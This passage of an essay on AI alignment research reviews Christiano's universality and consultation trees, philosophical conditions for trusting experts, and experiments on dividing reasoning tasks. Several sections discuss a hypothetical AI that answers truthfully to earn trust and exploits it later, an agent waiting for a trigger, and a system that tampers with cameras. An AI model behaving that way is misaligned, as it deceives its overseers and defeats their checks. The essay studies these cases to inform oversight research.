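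Philosophers are also familiar with the tree's difficulty in predicting its own answers. Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if it isn't certain what its own opinions are. Nobody can follow Reflection with a modest expert. If you learn exactly what its opinions are, you become certain of them, so you can't also adopt the expert's uncertainty about what they are.

A popular repair, New Reflection, requires you to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it also learned what its opinions were. This works for modest experts but also allows deference to some terrible ones. In one example from *Deference Done Better*, the world is equally likely to be in either of two states, and the expert always gives a probability of 0.8 to the wrong one. You can work out the true state from the expert's opinions, and so could the expert if it learned what they were. New Reflection is therefore satisfied,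 even though the expert would lose every bet on which state is true. A tree like this would be useless for scoring an agent, because the agent's reward depends on the numbers the tree outputs, not on what someone could infer from them.

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition called Total Trust, which Herrmann and colleagues use for delegating decisions. Under this condition, if the expert's estimate is at least t, yours should be too. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you expect its estimates to be at least as accurate as yours by every reasonable measure, not just by squared error. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) derives a similar result for measures that score all the expert's estimates together.

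The condition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible states, to which a person assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. She trusts an expert on every yes-or-no question about the states. A bet pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third, so she expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The expert expects to gain at least 0.3, whichever of its possible opinions it has, so she wouldn't let it choose whether to take the bet. Christiano's definition avoids this problem because it covers every bounded quantity.

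Total Trust allows an expert to be modest only if each set of opinions the expert might have is a weighted average of what it would think if it learned that it had those opinions and the other opinions it thinks it might have. Suppose an expert assigns probability 0.9 to state a when a is true and 0.2 when a is false. If it learned that its probability was 0.9, it would be certain of a. Its 0.9 meets the condition because 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9. The expert who is always wrong assigns probability 0.2 to a when a is true and 0.8 when a is false. No average of 1 and 0.8 is as low as 0.2, so this expert fails the condition.

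Total Trust is enough for the main step in Christiano's argument about informed oversight. If an agent chooses one action over another because the overseer expects it to be better, then an observer who totally trusts the overseer will expect it to be at least as good. But the observer might change her mind after learning what the agent believes.

One could prevent this by adding information about the program's beliefs to Total Trust, which would then require

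𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≥ t and Φ(𝔼²)] ≥ t

for every number t and every nice property Φ of the program's beliefs, with the same condition for "at most". None of these authors proposes this version, but it gives sensible results in the earlier examples. On the question of water, it accepts the tree with both surveys and rejects the tree with only the seismic survey. It also accepts some underconfident trees. Consider the agent from Herrmann and colleagues that always favours the right state but gives it a probability of only 0.8 when that state is a and 0.9 when it is b. On the question of which state is true, this agent passes against any program whose guesses are right at least half the time and at most 80% of the time. Against a program that is right 85% of the time, it fails. If the program guesses a, the observer's estimate for a is 0.85, but the agent never puts the probability of a above 0.8,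 so she might want to accept a bet on a that the agent would refuse.

### Trusting a tree only on certain questions

Total Trust doesn't by itself solve the problem of the observer's secrets, because an expert she totally trusts must be certain of everything she is certain of. But Dorst and colleagues also describe local deference, in which you trust an expert only about quantities that depend on the answer to a particular question. For example, you might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether last week's bananas are still good.

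*Local Trust*, a post based on their paper, gives numbers for such a forecaster:

| Her probability of rain | Share of days | Share of these days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

It rains on 40% of all days. If you learn that the forecaster's probability of rain is at least 75%, your own becomes 75%, so you totally trust her about rain. But if you learn that it is exactly 75%, yours becomes 70%. You would rather let her choose your bets than choose them without hearing her forecast, but you could do better still by hearing it and correcting it slightly. Neither Reflection nor Christiano's formula allows such a correction, so she would fail his test even on rain.

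Local trust also handles the example of the two fields. Suppose the farmer trusts the tree only about how deep the water is in each field. The depth in the west field depends only on those facts, and the tree knows it. The depth "where I will drill" also depends on her secret decision, so the tree doesn't have to know it.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the questions in advance. People who supervise an AI system could ask how much harm each of its possible actions would do. The tree would then need to know any secret that affects the harm, such as which medicine a patient is allergic to, but not a random number someone has just thought up. If the chosen questions left out an important kind of harm, the test would not protect against it.

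### A reasoner that trusts its future self

These philosophical results assume that the expert's probabilities are coherent. A coherent expert gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, but a tree with ten consultations may be unable to determine whether a large number is prime. Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction describes reasoners without this omniscience. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes more.

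*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) includes a theorem about how such a reasoner trusts its own later beliefs. Let φ be 1 if a certain statement is true and 0 if it is false, let q be the probability that the reasoner will give the statement on some later day, and let p be any threshold. In simplified notation, the theorem states that on day n

𝔼ₙ[φ × w(q)] ≳ p × 𝔼ₙ[w(q)]

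The weight w(q) is 0 when q ≤ p, rises steadily to 1 between p and p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows". So if the reasoner supposes that it will later give the statement a probability clearly above p, it already gives it a probability of about p or more. This resembles Total Trust, with the reasoner's present self as the observer and its future self as the expert.

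The weight rises gradually because the version with a sharp threshold is "false and undesirable". Suppose a statement works like the second payout machine and is true exactly if its own later probability is below 0.5. A reasoner that learned this probability was even slightly above 0.5 should conclude that the statement is false, not that it is probably true.

A logical inductor's probability for such a statement ends up very close to 0.5. Suppose the probability is at most 0.501, and let p be 0.5 and δ be 0.1. The weight is then at most 0.01. The left side is 0, because the statement is false whenever the weight is above 0, and the right side is at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The inequality is therefore off by at most 0.005, and the error shrinks as the later probability approaches 0.5.

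This suggests changing Christiano's formula so that the equality need only hold approximately and the observer receives information about the tree's numbers only to limited precision. A tree could then answer about 0.5 when asked what the second machine will pay, if the observer can't tell whether its answer is above or below 0.5.

The theorem also suggests Hugh himself as a natural observer. On his own, he is a consultation tree with a budget of zero, so he could judge larger trees of his own copies. These trees start with everything he knows, at least if the copies get all his memories and can read as much as he can.

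But nobody has proved a similar theorem for consultation trees. The theorem for logical inductors guarantees trust only in the long run, so it doesn't show how much trust a tree with a budget of a thousand deserves. It also concerns only the reasoner's own later beliefs, while universality requires the observer to keep trusting the tree even after she learns what some other program believes.

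## The argument that a careful tree could match any learned program

Nobody has proved that a consultation tree can be universal, but Christiano sketches, in an appendix to *Towards formalizing universality*, how a tree might dominate the kind of program that worries him most. Such a program, C, searches for a simpler program f that fits past answers, then applies f to new questions, as in machine learning.

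The observer trusts f because of its record, even if she doesn't know how it works. If the people in the tree can see the same questions and answers, they can trust it for the same reason. They treat each claim that f relies on as a hypothesis and update on how well it predicts the past answers, using Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much better one of them predicted the data. If this reproduces the observer's own reasoning, the people in the tree trust f's claims as much as she does, and she can't learn anything from C that they don't already know.

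### Deductions from stated axioms

In Christiano's easiest case, f makes a short series of deductions from the facts of a situation and general axioms, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". If f concludes that Bob is bluffing and so recommends a call, we can ascribe that belief about Bob to C, and the tree has to match it.

Suppose there are records of 100 bets by Bob, and his eyes twitched in 30 of his 50 bluffs and 10 of his 50 honest bets. According to f's axiom, Bob twitches in 60% of bluffs and 20% of honest bets. A rival hypothesis is that he twitches 40% of the time whether or not he is bluffing. Hugh gives each bet to a copy of himself, who calculates the probability of what Bob did under each hypothesis, and other copies multiply the results together. The records are about 5,600 times as likely under f's axiom as under the rival hypothesis.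 Even if Hugh initially gave the axiom a probability of 1%, he now gives it about 98%.

The tree can then follow f's steps on a new hand. If Bob's eyes twitch, and bluffs and honest bets are equally common, the probability that he is bluffing is about 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Because the tree follows the same steps as f, it also reaches every intermediate conclusion that f reaches.

This works because the axioms are in a language Hugh understands. Christiano notes that f might instead use alien concepts. The tree could still copy the deductions, but it wouldn't know what the conclusions meant.

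### Finding Alice among the atoms

The same problem arises if f answers questions by simulating a physical situation. Suppose f sets up the situation, uses a physics model M to predict what happens next, and reads the answer off the result. The tree can test M as it tested the axiom, by working out what M implies about past questions. But the tree doesn't learn from testing M what the atom-by-atom simulation of Alice and Bob implies about their moods.

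This requires a bridging hypothesis, for example "these atoms are Alice, and she is angry when these cells in her brain are active". Christiano describes two kinds of evidence for such a hypothesis. It may explain facts about people that the physics alone leaves unexplained, such as a record that Alice said she was angry on Tuesday. It may also fit general constraints we already know. For example, anger tends to follow insults and fade after a while, so the hypothesis becomes more probable if the supposed anger cells behave like this in the simulation.

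A tree that searches through many hypotheses needs a lot of evidence, because some will fit by luck. Suppose Alice has reported on various days whether she was angry, answering yes and no equally often. A hypothesis that has nothing to do with anger has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 reports. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses that take 100 bits to write down, and about 2⁸⁰ of them would match all 20 reports. After 120 independent reports, there is about a one-in-a-million chance that any hypothesis unrelated to anger still fits.

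Christiano hopes that finding the bridging hypothesis isn't much harder than finding M was. The search selected M because it helped answer questions about people and objects, so f must already contain part of the link between atoms and those things. For instance, if f can predict whether Alice will leave the room before noon, it must have some way to locate her among the atoms. The tree can start building the bridging hypothesis from that part of f. But if no past question depended on Alice's anger, f may contain nothing that identifies it.

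Collecting more of Alice's reports doesn't always help, because "Alice is angry" and "Alice is about to say that she is angry" fit them equally well. Ambiguities like this became central to Christiano's later work.

### A matrix with the largest determinant

Christiano expects that many kinds of reasoning work well but resemble neither deduction nor simulation. He invents an example to show what a tree would have to do. In it, every question calls for the same kind of forecast, such as the probability that the stock market will rise today. To answer, f fills in a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that it has the largest log determinant possible under certain constraints, then outputs the number in the top left corner.

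The matrix makes sense if each row, and the column with the same number, stands for a property that is either true (1) or false (0). The entry A(i, j) is then the expected value of Xᵢ × Xⱼ, which is the probability that both properties are true. The entries on the diagonal are the probabilities of single properties. The constraints follow from this reading:

- If the situation implies that Xᵢ is true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j), because "both are true" now just means that Xⱼ is true.
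- If Xᵢ and Xⱼ together imply Xₖ, then A(i, j) ≤ A(i, k).
- The matrix must be positive semidefinite. This means that the expected value of (aX₁ + bX₂ + …)² can't be negative for any numbers a, b and so on, since a square is never negative.

Two properties are enough to show how the method works. Let X₀ be "the market rises", with an unknown probability p, and let T be something certain, such as "the market is open". The matrix is

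| | X₀ | T |
|---|---|---|
| **X₀** | p | p |
| **T** | p | 1 |

The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, in this case p − p². Both the determinant and its logarithm are largest when p is 0.5, so f assigns a probability of 0.5 to a rise when it has no information about the market.

Now add X₁, "the central bank cuts interest rates", and suppose the news implies that a cut would make the market rise. Let q be the probability of a cut. Since a cut always comes with a rise, q is also the probability that both happen:

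| | X₀ | X₁ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X₀** | p | q | p |
| **X₁** | q | q | q |
| **T** | p | q | 1 |

The determinant is q × (p − q) × (1 − p). The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. This gives q = 1/3 and p = 2/3, so f forecasts a rise with probability 2/3. The factors are the probabilities of the three situations that remain possible (a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither), so the method has treated all three as equally likely.

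In an example this small, we can see why the method is sensible. Christiano chose it partly because of a theoretical argument that such matrices should tend to be accurate, but he doesn't think a tree could rely on that argument. The argument might be much harder to find than f, and a version that people could follow might be much longer than f. Other good methods may have no such argument. So the tree has to infer that f's method works from f's record of success.

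### Why the joint explanation is supposed to win

The tree can learn relatively easily from the record that f makes good forecasts. But the matrix in the example also contains a probability of 1/3 for a rate cut, and the tree has to know whether to believe it. The record includes only the forecasts in the top left corner and what the market did, and the rows have no labels.

A bridging hypothesis supplies the labels, and the tree can test them against the constraints. On days when the news implies that a cut would lift the market, f imposes the constraint that connects the first two rows. On other days it doesn't, and the method gives a rise and a cut each a probability of 1/2. The news explains why the constraint appears only on some days if the second row stands for a rate cut, but the pattern would be a coincidence if the row stood for rain in Paris.

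Even with the right labels, the tree could explain f's success in two ways. The first is that f picks the matrix with the largest log determinant among those that satisfy the constraints implied by the labels, and this happens to give good predictions. The second is that, under these labels, matrices with higher log determinants describe the world better. Someone who accepts the second explanation has a reason to believe the whole matrix, including the 1/3, while the first gives much less reason to trust entries that nobody has checked.

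Both explanations fit the record, so the tree has to compare them by their prior probabilities. Bayesians usually give simpler hypotheses higher priors. Christiano hopes the explanation about the world is simpler because it accounts for both why f's method respects constraints we know to be true and why it predicts well. The other explanation needs a separate claim for each. Suppose the separate claims take 75 bits to state, the joint explanation takes 50, and each additional bit halves the prior. The joint explanation is then about 34 million times as likely, and remains so however many forecasts come true.

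If the lengths were reversed, the tree would be just as confident that f's success was little reason to believe the rest of the matrix. Christiano therefore hopes that the joint explanation is simpler exactly when people would believe the matrix on reflection. If people would be unsure, the tree should divide its probability between the two explanations. Dominance requires this match to be close, because a tree that trusted the 1/3 much more or much less than the observer does would not satisfy the formula.

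### A program that designs another program

Some programs deserve trust before they have a track record. A powerful agent may start with strategies that worked in training, then use what it has learned to devise better ones and adopt them with little or no testing. In Christiano's example, a process f inside C designs a new reasoner g. The tree can't judge g by its past answers because g hasn't given any.

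We would trust g because we trust f, and f expects g to work. A tree that already dominates f knows f's reasons for expecting this. If f has forecast share prices well, for example, it may find that currency prices obey similar constraints and design g to forecast them. The tree would know about this similarity too. Dominating g is then the original problem again, except that the tree and the observer now start with f's knowledge as well as their own. If g designs another reasoner, the same argument applies.

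Each repetition may add some doubt. If each design independently has a 99% chance of being sound, a chain of 100 designs has only a 37% chance of being sound throughout. This doubt doesn't prevent dominance, because the observer's confidence falls as fast as the tree's. But it means a universal tree could leave everyone unsure whether to use the last reasoner in the chain.

The tree also has to know what counts as success for f. David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on Christiano's later research agenda, describes the difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). We usually explain why there is food on a shop's shelves by saying that its employees are competent and stacking shelves is their job. We could explain in the same way why an AI system that guards a diamond produces camera images of a safe diamond, but the explanation fits equally well whether the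 system protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Similarly, "g works because f wanted it to work" tells the tree very little unless it also knows what f wanted g to do and how.

If f chose g only because g did well in f's tests, f may not know why g works, and the tree would then have to interpret another opaque program. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about agents that design agents, but much more worried about opaque programs that work without a known explanation.

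### A process that tells the truth to earn trust

An opaque program might also perform well in order to gain people's trust. Christiano discussed this possibility with the researcher Wei Dai, starting from a harmless case. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had intuitions about which theorems were true. If other mathematicians prove many of these theorems, they have good reason to trust his intuitions, and a universal tree may trust them for the same reason. The tree has more work to do only if the intuitions also suggest facts that nobody can check. Christiano thinks that linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably creates no such work because it knows nothing that its user doesn't.

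Suppose a process P has made many true statements and now makes one that nobody can check. The tree can compare the hypothesis that P makes true statements with the hypothesis that P makes true statements only when someone can check them. Both predict the same record, so the odds between them never change, and Christiano relies on the first having a higher prior. Wei Dai objected that the second might still have a probability of almost 50%, which seems unsafe if people have to depend on such judgements many times. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and added that a process of the second kind is probably not catastrophic unless it also tries to derail the whole system.

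How safe this is depends on the gap between the two priors. If the exception for unchecked statements takes 20 extra bits to describe, the odds against it are about a million to one. Someone who relied on a thousand such processes would have about a 0.1% chance of being wrong about at least one of them. But nobody has shown how to calculate the gap for a real program.

The catastrophic case is a P that tells the truth to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later. Simplicity gives much less protection against this. A long list of exceptions makes a hypothesis improbable, but "P has a goal and plans well" may be quite short, and it explains every true statement in the record as well as the future lie. The tree was supposed to trust the matrix because one hypothesis explained two things at once, and the hypothesis that P is scheming has the same advantage. So P's outputs can't reveal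 whether it is honest, and a general preference for simple explanations may not either.

Christiano says that the problem lies in something inside P that its outputs don't show, and that a tree must know about it to dominate P. The tree therefore has to apply his strategy to P's internal states. This could work if P thinks about its plan while it answers ordinary questions. For example, it might go through steps that amount to "they will check this answer" and "if I answer falsely, they will stop trusting me". The tree could then test a bridging hypothesis about the first step by giving P other questions and seeing whether the corresponding state disappears when nobody can check the answer. But if P has only a rule for a situation that has never come up, as with the agent that waits for someone to factor RSA-2048, there may be no such state to find.

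The plan may also have existed only in whatever produced P, as with the lookup table in *Nuances with ascription universality*. Then the tree would have to test bridging hypotheses about the training process instead.

A researcher who had returned to ARC gave a more hopeful argument in a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of a simple fact about its training data, that the two words usually occur together. But "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a Bayesian wouldn't accept it as a basic fact about the data. It needs an explanation in terms of the model's machinery for planning, memory and inference, which gives the tree a reason to look inside P. However, an earlier comment there points out that a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming, so the tree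 might still settle on an innocent explanation that was simple but wrong.

### Whether every good method has a simple explanation

In his exposition of universality, Shimi sympathised with Christiano's argument but pointed out that it relies on the conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. He believes the conjecture is true.

Christiano's strategy requires only a weaker claim, that the tree can find an account of what the method's internal quantities stand for, and that this account is simple enough for a Bayesian to accept. He doesn't expect every good method to come with a clear argument for why it works. If there is no such account, the tree can learn only to trust the method's outputs. That may be harmless, because there may then be no reasonable way to ascribe further beliefs to the program. The danger is an account that is simple enough to count as a reasonable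 ascription but too complicated for the tree to find or accept.

ARC's research relies on a similar conjecture, the no-coincidence principle. According to Matolcsi, it says that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation in the right formal language that is not much longer than the statement itself. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but a short argument makes it plausible. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n and n + 2 are prime more or less independently, then about one number in (ln n)² begins a pair of twin primes, and the expected number of pairs grows without limit. ARC hopes that the behaviour of neural networks has explanations of this kind too. Matolcsi finds the principle dubious even for mathematics, though at least somewhat plausible.

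The simplest version, that an explanation is never longer than the program it explains, is probably false. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, but a regularity in the grid's behavior might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC argues that such a pattern can matter only if it often arises by chance, so a search that takes about as much computation as the simulation should find it. ARC calls the general conjecture plausible but says it has neither a strong argument for the conjecture nor a compelling counterexample.

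The evidence has not improved much since. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the organisation does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He also describes how the tree's strategy could fail completely. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, the tree would have nothing to interpret. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it appears, which Christiano's practical version of universality also allows.

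### What the people in the tree would have to do

Christiano calls his discussion of the matrix pretty speculative and says he has no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that really applies to it. A tree with a limited budget may have to compare hypotheses before it has worked out how well they fit the data. Christiano also hasn't combined the argument from past success with the argument about programs that design other programs, and he thinks a tight argument for universality would need both.

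The people in the tree would also have to do all this while seeing only the restricted range of inputs on which they behave reasonably. Christiano doesn't show that any such range is rich enough for the tree to remain universal.

Some of the work could still be done under this restriction. Each copy of Hugh can look at one of Bob's bets and pass on a number, so nobody has to see all 100. A matrix with 1,000 rows has about half a million different entries, but copies could check its constraints a few at a time. However, even if a perfect search proposes the sets of labels, people in the tree still have to judge which set makes sense. A person who could study the whole matrix might notice that one row behaves like an interest rate, when people who see only a few entries would not.

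## Whether insight can be broken into questions and answers

Christiano's argument requires people to work out what a program's heuristics imply while exchanging only questions and answers. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a post from early 2019, objects that the best human reasoning may not be reproducible this way. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, in a style unfamiliar to the mathematicians around him, and he credited his ability to his family goddess. A universal tree would have to dominate an AI theorem prover that reasoned as he did. The post accepts that explicit verbal steps are enough to check his theorems, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them. But it finds no reason to expect that such steps could reproduce the intuitions that led him to them, and it points out that no mathematician since has reasoned in his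 style.

Checking can also come long after discovery. In 2011 and 2012, researchers found that passing remarks in Ramanujan's notebooks about "simple properties" were deep results in number theory, which nobody had suspected for almost a century.

### A puzzle about house numbers

The post's main example is a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered 1 to n. The numbers before house x have the same total as the numbers after it, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. When his friend Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known immediately that the answer was a continued fraction and had asked himself which one, and then "the answer came to my mind".

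A commenter replied that a trained mathematician could get there by a short and ordinary route. The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and the numbers to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. If these are equal, then

x² = n(n + 1)/2

Multiplying both sides by 8 and adding 1 gives 8x² + 1 = (2n + 1)². If we write a for 2n + 1 and b for 2x, this becomes

a² − 2b² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, which every number theorist knows. It implies that a/b is very close to the square root of 2, and the standard way to find fractions close to a square root is to use its continued fraction, which here is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting this off after one term, then two, then three, gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, which is just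 too short, and 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204.

The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions at once. Ramanujan had spent years on continued fractions, so his flash of insight may have come from practice. The same seems true of a more famous story. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy said his taxi had a dull number, 1729, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number expressible as the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). He had written this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. Bruce Berndt, a mathematician who has proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks from that period, is convinced that nothing simply "came to" Ramanujan. Berndt thinks Ramanujan worked out every step, and that the steps are probably in the notebooks.

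If Berndt is right, words can express all of Ramanujan's reasoning. But the people in a tree would still have to choose the right steps from a huge number of possible ones. Suppose Hugh has never heard of Pell's equation. He can still solve the puzzle by giving each of the 451 possible values of n to a copy, who checks whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. The tree finds 288 without any insight. If the street may have up to a trillion houses, however, this method takes a trillion consultations. Only 16 street lengths up to a trillion solve the puzzle, and someone who knows the continued fraction can calculate each from the previous one with a few multiplications. A tree without the insight may therefore get the right answer but need far too large a budget.

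### Whether the tree needs the intuition itself

Dominance concerns what the tree believes, so the tree doesn't have to come up with ideas the way the program it dominates does. As with the random theorem prover, a perfect search or the program's own output can supply a theorem, and people only have to check it. Even if the objection is correct, they can do this checking in words, so the objection is weak for theorems whose proofs the tree has the resources to check.

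The objection has more force when the prover has good reason to believe a conjecture that nobody can prove yet. The tree can partly deal with this by recording how often the prover's conjectures turn out to be true. If about 90% of the earlier ones did, the tree can give a new one a probability of about 0.9. But this may not be enough for dominance. Suppose the prover gets half its conjectures by analogy with known identities, and 99% of these are true. It gets the other half by extending patterns in numerical examples, and 80% of these are true. Its output doesn't show which method produced a conjecture, so a tree that relies on the record gives every conjecture a probability of 0.895. An observer who learns that a conjecture came from an analogy raises her probability to 0.99, which makes the tree's probability too low.

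To pass the test, the tree has to find the internal state that distinguishes the two kinds of conjecture and learn what it implies. It also has to know anything else that someone could reasonably ascribe to the prover, such as a belief that two identities have a common cause. The tree therefore needs an interpretation of the prover's intuition, and justifying the prover's conclusions one at a time isn't enough. Nobody in the tree has to be able to produce the conjectures, much as a doctor can learn what a sniffer dog's behaviour means without being able to smell the disease.

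In the comments on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Wei Dai guessed that a tree would have to work out how the prover functions and then reproduce its reasoning. He found this plausible but thought it might take a very large amount of resources. Another commenter suggested that filtered-HCH, the version of the tree that checks its own transcripts, could avoid some of this work by treating as problematic any computation it can't understand with the resources it has. This would stop a hostile Ramanujan but also an honest one, so the tree would lose whatever his intuitions could have contributed.

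### Programmers with ten minutes each

Ought tested how well people can solve a problem in small pieces. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an idea and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and unfinished code to someone who had not seen the problem. The players had to work out for themselves how to divide the problems.

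The players started 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem, and the relay spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code, which nobody found in the time available. Players did better when someone had identified a task that made sense by itself. For example, a player who read that the program needed a fast test for prime numbers could write one without understanding the rest of the problem.

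Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. They made no rigorous comparison, and the players were spread over so many problems that only 25 of the 40 had chains of more than five people. The relay also differed from a consultation tree because players could not ask a question and wait for the answer. Whatever a player had come to understand in ten minutes was lost unless it was in the notes, whereas Hugh still has his own understanding of the question when the answers come back.

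Ought later moved from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of other people's work. In its argument-checking study (Ought 2020), participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Judgements without any such division did no better than chance at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Trees with one or two levels of argument did better, and those with two levels were more likely to expose a weak step beneath a false claim. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judgements. The arguments had at most five steps and were divided up before participants saw them. The study therefore supports the concession in the Ramanujan objection that a tree can check arguments, but it doesn't test whether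 people could have found them.

### Wentworth's argument from organizations

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that the result of the relay should have been predictable without an experiment. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and says that anyone who has worked in a company knows how badly people divide up intellectual problems. He attributes this only partly to departmental politics. He thinks most bureaucrats try to help, but coordination is scarce, and so are good interfaces, meaning ways to split a task so that people can work on one part while knowing little about the others.

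One of his examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but he expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in law. For centuries, people have had a strong financial incentive to solve this problem. A commenter who had designed hardware described the same difficulty within a team. He said ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, which someone who sees only the question about the laser won't think of. He doubted that 100 people with a tenth of the time each could finish the project at all.

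Wentworth presented his argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He acknowledged that production lines and competitive markets divide problems well, and he was much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But he argued that a tree used for AI safety has to divide almost every problem it is given, and a single sub-problem that people can't divide may ruin the result.

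He also cited the relay, where one participant said progress mostly didn't accumulate until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. That happened on some problems, but on one called Prize Strings, Goldhaber and Evans report three attempts in which players quickly built on each other's work and reached the correct answer.

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons why copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies have no conflicting interests because training rewards them only for solving the problem. They can work one after another, so tasks that are hard to do in parallel aren't a problem. And iterated amplification doesn't require the collaboration to be efficient. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the next model can learn from them and the process can start again. If every round kept its gain, 25 rounds would produce more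 than a tenfold improvement. Wentworth objects that large groups may gain nothing, which would leave no improvement for the next model to learn.

Wei Dai challenged the comparison with companies, arguing that economic theories of why firms are inefficient nearly all assume that people have different interests, and that in these theories the inefficiencies mostly disappear if everyone wants the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating which risks were acceptable. They saved most of this effort by charging a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Negotiating had been hard because nobody knew how much an activity was worth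 to someone else, and people who share goals can still lack this knowledge.

Wei Dai replied that detailed, laborious work isn't necessarily a problem for HCH, which has an infinite supply of free labour. This defends unlimited HCH well but universality less well, because Christiano wants the larger tree to need only k times the budget of the smaller one. If poor coordination makes every tree 50 times slower, a larger k can make up for it. If the slowdown grows with the size of the tree, as Wentworth thinks it does in bureaucracies, no constant k is large enough.

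Shah was more hopeful about trees, but he too had predicted that the relay would struggle. He had expected one hard problem to take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take one person, or over 250 hours of work and 1,500 turns. He would have been significantly more optimistic if each person had had 30 minutes. He also noted that every member of a human organization has to learn how it works, whereas copies of one model have to learn this only once, so they could use far more elaborate procedures. Wentworth accepted this difference, but said that if proposals depend on it, it should be central to them, and people should already be testing such procedures on human teams.

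### Models that follow a given division

Language models can now do the work that Ought's volunteers did, in far larger numbers. But many of the successes come from tasks that researchers already knew how to divide, including the five puzzles in the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. To find the first step of the shortest route from x to y, for example, their procedure takes the model's best guess, compares it with either a second guess or a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer to y. Over many rounds of training, the guesses improve until they are right. The researchers came up with this clever idea themselves and wrote it into the program that did the splitting.

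EleutherAI, a research group, later tested the language model GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, where the brackets show how to break up the problem. With one level of nesting, the model was right 66% of the time when it worked step by step and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures fell to 17% and 1.6%. Working step by step helped at every level, but a single wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong.

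Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how to keep such mistakes from accumulating. Their task is the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, makes one move. It receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system asks repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and all the wrong calls agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the wrong answer with probability

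1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

For an error rate of one in a thousand and k = 3, this is about one in a billion. The expected number of mistakes over the whole task is therefore about 0.001, compared with about 1,050 if the system accepted the first answer each time. The system made no mistakes in the actual run.

This calculation assumes independent errors, as with the three checks in filtered-HCH. But the model repeatedly made errors on some positions, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these tended to come from confused reasoning.

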